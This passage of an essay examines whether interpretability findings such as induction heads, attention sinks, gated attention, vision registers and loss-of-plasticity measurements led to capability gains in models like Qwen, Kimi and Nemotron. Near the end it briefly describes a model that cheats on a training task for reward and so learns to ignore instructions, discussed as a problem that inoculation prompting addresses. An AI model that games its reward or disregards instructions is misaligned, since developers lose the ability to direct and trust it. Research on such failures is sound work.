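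| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 17% |

Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot makes Kimi and Nvidia makes Nemotron. In Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, the remaining attention is gated, and gated attention has its own connection to interpretability. Ling 2.5, with about a trillion parameters, uses attention in only one layer out of eight. The practice was still spreading in the second half of 2026. In August, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with the usual three-to-one mixture, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. GLM-5.3-Flash, mentioned in Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026), also combines Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary attention layers.

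The developers report large gains. Kimi (2026) announced that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that generates text five times as fast as other leading open models at similar accuracy. But both models combine the layers that need less computation with several other changes, and Raschka warns that without matched comparisons nobody can tell how much mixing layer types contributes.

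Two projects come closer to a fair test. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* reports that its mixture beat full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, and presents this as a first. Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter model that is almost identical to the earlier Olmo 3 except for its architecture. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, which announced the model in March 2026, calls it the best open model for studying hybrids. Its developers chose Gated DeltaNet after careful experiments, and partly because theory suggests it can learn features that neither attention nor Mamba can.

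MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used linear attention in earlier models but returned to full attention in every layer of M2, released in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He wrote that the company is still working on more efficient attention, but that it has some way to go before it definitively beats full attention in a real industrial system. According to Raschka in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the problem was that linear attention seemed fine on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

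According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, published in May 2026, the methods that use less computation had badly damaged M2's "multi-hop reasoning", the ability to connect separate clues across a long document. MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3. Each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, which saves computation without returning to a fixed-size summary.

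MiniMax's experience also shows that the small tests can miss failures on tasks with several steps. Associative recall requires only one lookup. To follow a chain of clues, a model has to use the result of one lookup to decide what to look up next, and an error at any step makes the answer wrong. A design could pass the simple test and still fail when a user needs to reconcile two clauses of a contract.

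### Lasting spillover, or an idea that search would have found

On one reading, the induction-head work led to a lasting capability gain. Fu and colleagues and the Hyena team said they drew on it. Tri Dao, joint first author of the H3 paper, went on to develop Mamba-2 with Albert Gu, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) cites their work for the layers that do most of the text processing in Nvidia's models. Poli and colleagues found in 2024 that an attention share of about a quarter worked best. Alibaba and Moonshot now use a similar share, though the layers they use to save computation are of a different kind. The tests have stayed in use longer than the models designed around them. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), for example, compares new designs on recall and copying, and explains induction heads as background.

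The other reading is that developers would have reached the same designs without knowing about induction heads. Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, so they already had a strong reason to look for an alternative that takes less. They could see from perplexity alone that Gated State Spaces lagged behind transformers, and adding two attention layers closed the gap without any diagnosis. The associative recall task also predates the interpretability work. Fu and colleagues took it from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others on "fast weights", a memory that a network rewrites as it reads.

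SemiAnalysis (2026) traces Kimi Delta Attention back through Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet to linear attention. H3 and Hyena aren't in that line, although H3 also borrowed from linear attention. When a key recurs with a new value, DeltaNet moves the stored value towards the new one, which improves on a plain running sum that adds the two together. Raschka describes this memory as a small set of fast weights, which connects it to the research that produced the recall task. The case for interpretability's influence is therefore stronger for Nemotron, through Dao, than for Qwen or Kimi, but even Nemotron's link is mostly a shared researcher and a shared set of tests.

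The second reading is better supported for today's large models. Chan was right about H3 itself when he commented that no such advance had persisted with scale, and induction heads had at most a modest influence on the design of the mixtures that did persist. Those mixtures also don't fit well with the expectation that designed structure will fade, since Moonshot now uses one in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thousand times the size of the largest H3 hybrid.

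Nobody can reconstruct how much sooner good designs appeared because of the tests. Perplexity shows that a design is worse but not what it lacks, and a team that knows what is missing can skip many failed attempts. Olsson and colleagues published their finding in March 2022, partly in the hope of making AI safer. By the end of that year, Fu and colleagues had used it to diagnose what earlier designs lacked, design a new layer and build a language model with 2.7 billion parameters.

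## Attention sinks and the changes to transformers that followed

The attention layers of Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have a small learned gate that can shut off a head's output. The gate deals with attention sinks, an oddity that researchers noticed by examining where heads direct their attention. Large models still use the gate, so it is a better candidate than H3 for a case where such an insight had a lasting effect. But engineers had used gates in neural networks for decades, so it is hard to tell how much the insight contributed.

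### Why heads attend to the first token

In most trained transformers, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. By that standard, 99% of the heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had one. When the researchers fed the model random tokens instead of real text, 91% still did.

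The cause is the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to one, which applies even to an induction head that finds no earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the text has five tokens, and the head's match scores are 4 for the first and 0 for the rest. The first token's weight is then

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 4e^0} = \frac{54.6}{58.6} \approx 0.93$$

and the other four get about 1.7% each. The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors, using these weights. During training, the first token's value vector becomes very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If all five tokens had scored 0, each would have got 20%, and the head would have added a blend of five irrelevant words.

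The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. But the score it needs to get most of the attention grows with the length of the text. Among 1,000 tokens, if the others score 0, a score of 4 gets the first token only 5% of the attention, and it needs about 9.5 to get 93%. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), from researchers at Qualcomm, reports that as heads learn to output nothing, training keeps raising these scores, which produces extreme values elsewhere in the network. Those values make it hard to store a model's activations in a compact, low-precision format.

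Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see when sinks form. Under their standard settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, once the model had begun to predict text reasonably well. Models trained on much less data didn't develop them.

The team then gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% had one on the extra key. The loss barely changed. Removing the requirement that attention weights add up to one also eliminated nearly all the sinks, but it didn't reliably improve the models. The loss was slightly lower at 60 million parameters (3.70 against 3.73) and slightly higher at 1 billion (3.10 against 3.07).

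Later work supports this explanation. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that ordinary attention needs a sink to solve a task in which the model must gather information when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. A version of attention without the sum-to-one rule solves the same task with no sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from a very small model, and concluded that the objective, not the architecture, produces sinks. The two results are compatible if a sink needs both the sum-to-one rule and a task that sometimes requires heads to do nothing.

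*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's attention sink to three interacting components and shows that disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves it. But other models develop sinks without some of these components, so a repair designed for GPT-2's circuit might not work in them.

### Running a model on very long text

The first practical use of the finding changed how people run models without changing the models themselves. A transformer's store of keys and values grows as it generates text, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only those of the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that this makes the model's predictions far worse. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens,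 but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

In the five-token example, if the software deletes the first token, the other four go from 1.7% of the attention each to 25%. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds information from irrelevant tokens at full strength, and the same thing happens in heads throughout the network.

To test whether the opening words mattered because of their meaning, the team replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the model needed something in those positions, but the content hardly mattered.

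Their method, StreamingLLM, therefore keeps the first four tokens along with a moving window of recent ones, and it needs no retraining. Llama 2 and three other families of models ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens. Generation was up to 22.2 times as fast as with the only alternative of acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for each new token. Nvidia and Hugging Face have added the method to their software for running models. A chatbot using it can continue a conversation indefinitely, but can no longer use text that has dropped out of the window.

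Xiao and colleagues also trained a model of 160 million parameters with a meaningless extra token at the start of every training sample. The model then needed to keep only that token, and it did about as well as an ordinary model on standard benchmarks.

This is a fairly clear example of insight leading to an improvement. The team saw a failure, examined the attention patterns, proposed a cause, tested it with the line breaks and designed a remedy based on it. Trial and error could also have found the remedy, but few engineers would think to preserve four tokens that carry no useful information.

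### Blank tokens in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each one as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noted that DINOv2, an image model from Meta, did badly with a method for finding objects that had worked well with its predecessor. About 2% of DINOv2's patches had activations roughly ten times as large as those of the rest, mostly in plain areas of background.

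The researchers trained probes to find out what these patches contained. A probe could identify an ordinary patch's position in the image 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23%. A probe given a single patch from a photograph of an aircraft could identify the type of aircraft 17% of the time from an ordinary patch and 79% from an outlier. The researchers concluded that the network was overwriting uninformative patches with information about the whole image.

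They therefore gave the network a few blank tokens, called registers, which contain no part of the image and which the model discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the image patches. With four registers, which add less than 2% to the computation, DINOv2's score on one test of finding objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4. Its accuracy at classifying images rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. The object-finding score of OpenCLIP, another image model, fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

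Darcet and colleagues credit the idea of registers to a 2020 paper on Memory Transformers, which used similar tokens to improve translation. Their contribution was to find a specific fault in image models that these tokens would fix. Registers are still in use, and *ViT-5* (2026), a design for image models, includes four by default.

The explanation has held up less well than the fix. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes adding registers to already trained models without further training, and reports that a single token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained ones. This suggests that registers may mainly hold the large activations, and that storing information about the image may matter less than Darcet and colleagues thought. If so, their insight was useful to engineers even though it was not quite right.

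### A gate that lets a head output nothing

The blank tokens give unwanted attention somewhere harmless to go. A gate removes the need for such a place. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token's activations $x$:

$$\text{gated output} = \text{output} \odot \sigma(W x)$$

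Training sets the matrix $W$, and the function $\sigma$ maps its results into the range from 0 to 1. At 0 the head adds nothing, wherever it attends, and at 1 it behaves like an ordinary head.

Qiu and colleagues, who mostly worked at Alibaba, compared more than 30 variants. They put gates at five different points in the attention layer, and tried separate gates for each head, gates shared between heads, and gates that add to the output instead of multiplying it. They used models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and ordinary models with 1.7 billion. The larger models gave these results after training on 400 billion tokens:

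| Variant | Perplexity | Share of the best gate's gain | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | – | 46.7% |
| A gate for every number in a head's output | 5.761 | 100% | 4.8% |
| One gate for each head's output | 5.792 | 88% | 7.3% |
| The same gates shared by all heads | 5.801 | 85% | 30.1% |
| Gates on the values, before averaging | 5.820 | 78% | 29.7% |
| Gates that can't close more than halfway | 5.900 | 48% | 45.1% |
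| Fixed gates that ignore the input | 5.917 | 41% | 36.4% |

The best gate added 201 million parameters and lowered the loss by about 0.045 nats. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The version with one gate per head added just 1.6 million parameters and did nearly as well as the best gate.

Gates also made training more stable. With 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model failed to train at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08 (lower is better). The ordinary model's best perplexity, at a lower learning rate, was 7.36. On a test of long texts, both kinds of model scored about 80 out of 100 at 32,000 tokens. After the researchers extended both to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

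Alibaba soon used the gate in Qwen3-Next. Alibaba Cloud said it helps eliminate attention sinks and extreme activations, which keeps the model numerically stable. Qwen3.5's attention layers also have the gate, and Rizwan and colleagues describe it in Kimi K3's. They also point out that the published evidence about sinks stops at 128,000 tokens, and that Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 gives only benchmark scores, though the model can take in a million tokens.

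OpenAI used a different remedy in its open model gpt-oss. Each head has a learned number $b$, which adds an empty entry to the attention formula:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\exp(b) + \sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

With $b = 4$ and five tokens that all score 0, the tokens share about 8% of the attention and the other 92% goes to an empty entry. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss sends between 34% and 48% of its attention to this entry.

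### Is this what Sutton warned against?

The gate and the empty entry contain no knowledge of language, and registers contain none of images. A gate lets the network silence a head, but training determines which heads and when. If a much larger network had no use for the gate, it could learn to leave it open. By that rough test, the gate removes an obstacle to learning, and Sutton's warning against building in domain knowledge doesn't apply to it.

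The obstacle came from the design of attention, which requires each head's weights to add up to one. This amounts to assuming that a head always has something worth reading. Networks learned to get around that assumption with attention sinks, and researchers who discovered this could then relax the assumption. Understanding what networks learn can therefore lead designers to build fewer assumptions into them, which is what Sutton recommends.

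Wang's experiments give a more mixed picture of what happens with scale. He argues that a gate both lets a head abstain when it finds nothing relevant and filters noise out of what the head does read. To separate these effects, he trained matched models with the empty entry, which only allows abstention, and with both the empty entry and a gate. He trained each version three times at each of four sizes. Adding the empty entry lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters but by only 0.0052 at 124 million. Wang's explanation is that larger ordinary models are better at using sinks to imitate abstention. With the better of his two gates, the further gain from filtering grew from 0.0036 nats to 0.0089 at 350 million parameters.

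So the help with abstention seems to fade as networks learn to abstain without it, much as Sutton's account of built-in knowledge would suggest, while the help with filtering grows. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend for abstention is uncertain. At 350 million parameters, the average gain from the help with abstention rose again to 0.0103, mostly because of one unusual run out of three.

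The teams behind these changes were trying to make models cheaper to run or better at their tasks. Their work shows that studying networks can make them more capable, but it isn't strictly capability spillover, because safety wasn't the motive. A safety researcher who published the same finding about sinks would have given engineers the same information.

### Which came first, the explanation or the gain?

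Potts counts the study of attention sinks among the analyses that he thinks led to fundamental improvements. The history of the gate, the most widely adopted change, fits this account less clearly.

Gates were a standard part of neural networks long before anyone described attention sinks. LSTMs had them in 1997, and the SwiGLU activation function uses one too. Qiu and colleagues describe noticing the benefit while testing Switch Heads, an earlier design that uses gates to choose between several sets of attention parameters. Much of the improvement remained when they used only one set, which left the gate nothing to choose between. They then ran their large comparison and analysed the designs that performed best. They seem to have found the gain by trial and error and explained it afterwards.

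Qiu and colleagues' own results also suggest that removing sinks wasn't the main source of the gain. Gates on the values achieved 78% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, and shared gates 85%, although both left about 30% of attention on the first token. Rescaling each head's output, which added almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847. They attribute much of the benefit to nonlinearity. An ordinary transformer applies two matrices in a row between a head's value vectors and its final output, and together these can do no more than one matrix. A gate between them lets the pair compute more.

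But *Quantizable Transformers* had proposed gated attention two years earlier, starting from the insight that heads were learning to do nothing. The gate was designed to make that easy. The goal was models that would survive compression, and the gated models did, while performing as well as before and sometimes better. Qiu and colleagues cite this as the work closest to their own. They don't say that it gave them the idea, and the two groups may have arrived at the same design independently.

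A third route is to find a flaw by reading the formula, without trial and error or looking inside a trained network. In 2023 Evan Miller pointed out that the attention formula gives a head no way to output nothing, and proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. The empty entry in gpt-oss is a learned version of his fix. Measurements on trained networks did show how much the flaw mattered. Xiao and colleagues tested Miller's version in their small model, which still relied on its first few tokens.

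Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed that gates remove sinks, though this doesn't show that removing sinks is why gates help. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that a gate eliminates sinks only if it responds to the current context, while fixed gates and gates that depend only on the token or its position do not. Sinks therefore seem to be a substitute that the network learns when it has no gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates also suppressed sinks in a model with 410 million parameters and weakened the training signal that seems to produce extreme activations.

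However, Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect on sinks in models of about a million parameters, though they caution that such small models don't predict what happens in large ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that a change outside the attention layers improved finished Qwen3 models more than gates did. In that comparison, the researchers added the gates only during fine-tuning, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained with them from the start.

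One successful design can't show whether insight or trial and error deserves the credit, because the same gate would work equally well either way. Several other kinds of evidence could:

- **Dated records.** Alibaba's experiment logs would show whether anyone had connected gates with sinks before the first promising run. This is the most direct evidence, but only the company has it.
- **Predictions made in advance.** If the explanation is a good guide, researchers should be able to use it to rank new variants before training them. In the results above, variants with smaller sinks generally had lower perplexity, but the researchers worked that out after seeing the scores.
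- **A race.** Two teams could get the same computing budget and the same flawed design, with only one team allowed to look inside the trained network. If that team regularly needed fewer training runs to find an equally good fix, the difference would measure what insight is worth.
- **Failures.** Papers rarely describe the insights that led nowhere. Someone would need to count how often changes based on an insight succeed, and compare that with the success rate of changes that engineers simply try.

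The race would be the most informative, but it would have to cover many different flaws, since either team could get lucky on one. Small models would make it affordable, but the value of a fix can change with scale, as Wang's results suggest.

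## Loss of plasticity: Sutton's own study of what happens inside networks

Sutton has studied the inside of trained networks himself. He and five other researchers at the University of Alberta wrote *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. They found that networks gradually lose the ability to learn if training goes on long enough, measured what had changed inside them, and tested a remedy. This is some evidence that Sutton did not mean the bitter lesson as a warning against studying how trained networks work.

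### Networks that stop learning

Developers usually train a network once and then freeze its parameters. When they have a lot of new data, they often discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Continuing to train the old network would cost less if it could still learn as well as a new one. Dohare and colleagues use the term "loss of plasticity" for an old network's failure to do this. It is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

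Their first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at a time, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Each pair had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The pairs didn't get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy had to come from the network. It classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did about as well as a simple linear model, and with some learning rates it did worse.

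In the second experiment, an 18-layer network was trained on five image classes from the CIFAR-100 collection, then given five more at a time until it had all 100. The team kept training it on the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. At each stage, they compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but the advantage was gone after 40 classes, and with all 100 the continually trained network was 5% less accurate.

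The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Every 2 million time steps, the team changed the friction between its feet and the floor. The standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every time. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. Forgetting was part of the problem here, since the robot lost both a good way of walking and the ability to relearn one.

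### What changed inside the networks

Between the first task and the last, the only thing that differs in the learner is its weights, the parameters that set the strength of the connections between neurons. They start as small random numbers, so the team looked for useful properties of that starting state that training destroys. For this they used a cheaper problem, a sequence of 800 tasks in recognising handwritten digits, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Three things changed as the networks got worse at learning:

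- **More dead neurons.** A dead neuron outputs zero for every image. Training then has no information about how to adjust its incoming weights, so it tends to stay dead. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the neurons had died after 800 tasks.
- **Larger weights.** The average size of the weights rose steadily, and large weights often slow learning. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one reason. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by two leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, the signal that tells the training program how to adjust them. Each adjustment is then smaller, although the weights need larger ones to change the output by the same amount.
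- **Less varied activations.** The neurons in a layer became more alike, so many of them added little.

The team measured variety by the effective rank. If $p_k$ is the share of a layer's activity that lies along the $k$-th independent direction, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Four directions with 25% each give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single neuron could.

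### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard calculation for working out how to change each parameter during training. Random starting weights give a network variety, but ordinary training supplies them only once. Continual backpropagation keeps supplying them by resetting a few little-used neurons. After each ordinary update, the program does the following in every layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each neuron. With $h$ for the neuron's output and $w_k$ for its outgoing weights, the score becomes
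$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$
A neuron with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 1 and −3 contributes $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ at that step. A neuron gets a low score if it is usually quiet or has weak connections to the next layer.
2. It sets aside the young neurons. A newly reset neuron has a score of zero, so without protection the program would immediately reset it again. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a neuron was safe for its first 1,000 updates.
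3. It works out how many resets are due by multiplying the number of older neurons by a small replacement rate and adding the result to a running total. With 512 neurons and a rate of 0.00001, the total grows by about 0.005 per update, so one neuron is due for a reset roughly every 200 updates.
4. When a reset is due, it picks the older neuron with the lowest score. It gives that neuron new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new neuron can't disturb the network until training finds a use for it.

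On the ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation did best, although two older methods also kept the network able to learn: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and Shrink and Perturb, which also adds a little random noise to every weight. By the 5,000th pair, continual backpropagation needed ten passes through the images to reach its best accuracy, while a fresh network needed about 125. It also eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. The walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps, but this required adding a mild L2 penalty, because results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

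On the scrambled digits, the team compared the methods' effects inside the network:

| Method | Dead neurons | Weights | Effective rank | Ability to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Increase | Grow | Falls | Declines |
| L2 regularisation | Increase | Stop growing | Lower than in ordinary training | Declines less |
| Shrink and Perturb | Fewer | Stop growing | Lower than in ordinary training | Almost steady |
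| Dropout | As in ordinary training | As in ordinary training | As in ordinary training | Declines more |
| Continual backpropagation | Almost none | Stop growing | Stays high | Steady |

Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, worsened the loss of plasticity, but none of the three measurements reflected this. L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb left the network with less variety than ordinary training did, but better able to learn. The measurements therefore explain only part of the problem, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge. They also call their usefulness score a heuristic, and it does nothing to prevent forgetting.

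### Did the measurements lead to the remedy?

Continual backpropagation came before most of these measurements. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021) introduced it in *Continual Backprop* after observing that networks learned worse over time. They reasoned that the random starting weights must have some valuable property, and that renewing them should preserve it. Their method extended a 2013 algorithm by Mahmood and Sutton that proposed random features and replaced the least useful ones. Inside the network, they tracked only the size of the weights. Measurements of dead neurons and effective rank came later and helped explain why the method worked, much as Alibaba's researchers seem to have explained their attention gate after finding that it helped.

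A follow-up co-authored by Sutton contains a clearer case of inspection leading to an improvement. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes. Its layer normalisation multiplies the rescaled activations by a learned number $\gamma$. They found that $\gamma$ became very small during continual training, which shrank the gradients reaching earlier layers, so they replaced $\gamma$ with $1+\gamma$. Their training included an L2 penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, so the change presumably helped because a $\gamma$ of zero now leaves the rescaled activations unchanged instead of setting them to zero.

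With this change, the gap in final accuracy between the continually trained network and one trained from scratch fell from nearly ten percentage points to four. None of the reset methods had narrowed the gap without it. The change is tiny and builds in no knowledge of images, and the researchers found it by looking at a number inside the network.

### Tests on transformers and language models

Continual backpropagation, the original remedy, has not worked well in transformers. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that it couldn't preserve the ability to learn in a network with layer normalisation, which transformers normally use. Resetting individual weights instead of whole neurons worked in more settings, but didn't fully solve the problem in the vision transformer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained a larger vision transformer on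 200 tasks. Its average accuracy was 14.9% below that of a network they restarted for every task. Five versions of continual backpropagation helped only slightly, while a method that regulates the size of each update helped much more.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most direct test on language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

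Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though the effect was small. The smallest declined from the first cycle and one with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The team fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token blocks, $T$, that a model with $P$ parameters can process before the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

For a model with a billion parameters, this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits what Springer and colleagues found earlier: models of this size were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. Since doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of less than two, the team concludes that scale alone won't solve the problem.

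But it may postpone the problem for a very long time. For a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, probably far more than a developer would use in one training run. The estimate is very uncertain because a model that size would be 3,000 times larger than any the team tested. Loss of plasticity would matter most for a system that never stops training, which is what Sutton wants to build.

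It also isn't clear how much the problem depends on the artificial way researchers switch tasks. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), it is less serious when the data change gradually. But the language models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, with no switches.

The language models showed some of the same internal changes as the smaller networks, but not reliably. In a 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the neurons in one layer had become nearly inactive. A 12-million-parameter model declined more, yet its share of inactive neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle. The team found no single measurement that could diagnose the problem in every model.

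### Sutton's practice and his essay

Nothing in continual backpropagation is specific to photographs or walking, so it meets Sutton's requirement that an agent's design contain nothing specific to the world. It also combines learning with a form of search, as Sutton recommends in his essay, because it keeps adding random neurons and discarding the least useful ones.

The Decoder reports that Sutton cites the bitter lesson against today's AI systems and considers their inability to learn continually their main problem. He proposes an alternative agent design called Oak. NeurIPS's abstract for his talk, *The Oak Architecture*, describes an agent that learns a separate learning rate for every weight and builds abstractions in a five-step progression. Oak therefore has a good deal of designed structure, and Sutton's work on plasticity shows that he doesn't object to studying why networks fail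 and changing their design accordingly. Citing him to support the claim that insight into networks can't improve them conflicts with his own research.

His research is much weaker evidence about the kind of insight that most interpretability researchers want. The share of dead neurons is a summary statistic, and a program can calculate it without anyone knowing whether the network recognises digits or controls a robot. It doesn't show what the remaining neurons compute. Sutton could consistently think that such statistics are useful and that tracing features and circuits is hopeless, especially since he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex in his essay. The *Nature* paper also had five other authors, appeared five years after the essay, and isn't an attempt to interpret it.

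The boundary between these kinds of insight isn't sharp, though. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a technique from research on circuits to restore a language model's ability to learn. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions. Training for 32 passes through the data left the model overconfident and hard to improve by reinforcement learning, while two passes left more room for improvement.

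To repair the overtrained model, the researchers first averaged its parameters with those of the original. They then used logit attribution, which splits the score for a predicted word into the contributions of individual neurons, to find the neurons most responsible for the overconfident predictions, and reset these to their original values. Reinforcement learning then worked again, and the repaired model ended up better on unfamiliar kinds of task than the model trained for two passes. Attribution identifies which neurons to reset, as the usefulness score does in continual backpropagation, but it measures how neurons affect particular predictions. The researchers still used it only to rank neurons, and they didn't need to know what any of them represented.

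## Training guided by human-readable concepts inside the model

Two 2026 projects use human-readable concepts to control what a network learns, so unlike Liu and colleagues' repair, they depend on knowing what parts of the network represent. In both projects the network still learns for itself, but people's ideas help determine what it learns, so Sutton's warning is harder to apply than it was to hand-written chess rules.

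### Splitting a training update into labelled parts

Developers have only coarse control over what a model learns. They choose the data and the reward, train the model, test it, and change the data if it has learned an unwanted behavior. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed intentional design, in which developers would use interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from each example and then change what it learns. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, wrote the essay, having earlier worked on the search for human concepts in AlphaZero.

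His example is a text where someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time, because it can't teach one without the other.

To separate them, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction serves as a feature, and software gives it a label in plain language. Let $f_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, $a_{i,t}$ its strength at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $g_t$ the gradient at that position, which describes how changing the activations would change the loss. The feature's score is

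$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_{i,t}\,(f_i\cdot g_t)$$

A feature gets a large score if it is active in the text and the update pushes strongly along its direction. The scores for the pirate text showed the model learning useful features and pirate speech. They also showed it learning encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with either.

Someone could then write "stop talking like a pirate", and the training program would leave out the pirate parts of the update and keep the rest. To do this at scale, Goodfire wants a language model to choose which parts to keep for every example, guided by written principles.

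### Why blocking the pirate direction fails

The obvious method is to delete the unwanted part of the gradient. If $v$ is the pirate direction, with length 1, the training program replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - (g\cdot v)\,v$$

If the only two dimensions were arithmetic and pirate speech, blocking the pirate direction would change a gradient of (3, 4) to (3, 0). But the training texts are still full of pirate words, and predicting them still lowers the loss, so the model learns to produce them another way. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath explained that parts throughout a model can support talking like a pirate. If the program blocks the direction halfway through the network, training changes later layers instead.

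He prefers methods that change what the model learns from the data. One such method, published by other researchers, is inoculation prompting. If a model is told not to cheat on a training task but gets a high reward for cheating anyway, it learns to ignore instructions. If the instructions say that cheating is fine in this task, it learns much less from the reward about how to behave elsewhere. Similarly, a developer could put "talk like a pirate" in front of the arithmetic texts. The instruction would account for the pirate words, so training would be less likely to make them the model's normal way of speaking.

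Inoculation prompting applies the same instruction to all the data, whereas intentional design is supposed to make a separate choice for each example. Goodfire writes that algorithms for doing this exist but doesn't describe its own. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the company is holding back some details for commercial reasons and so that it can stop if a technique turns out to be dangerous, so outsiders can't yet check how well the selection works.

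### Rewards from probes

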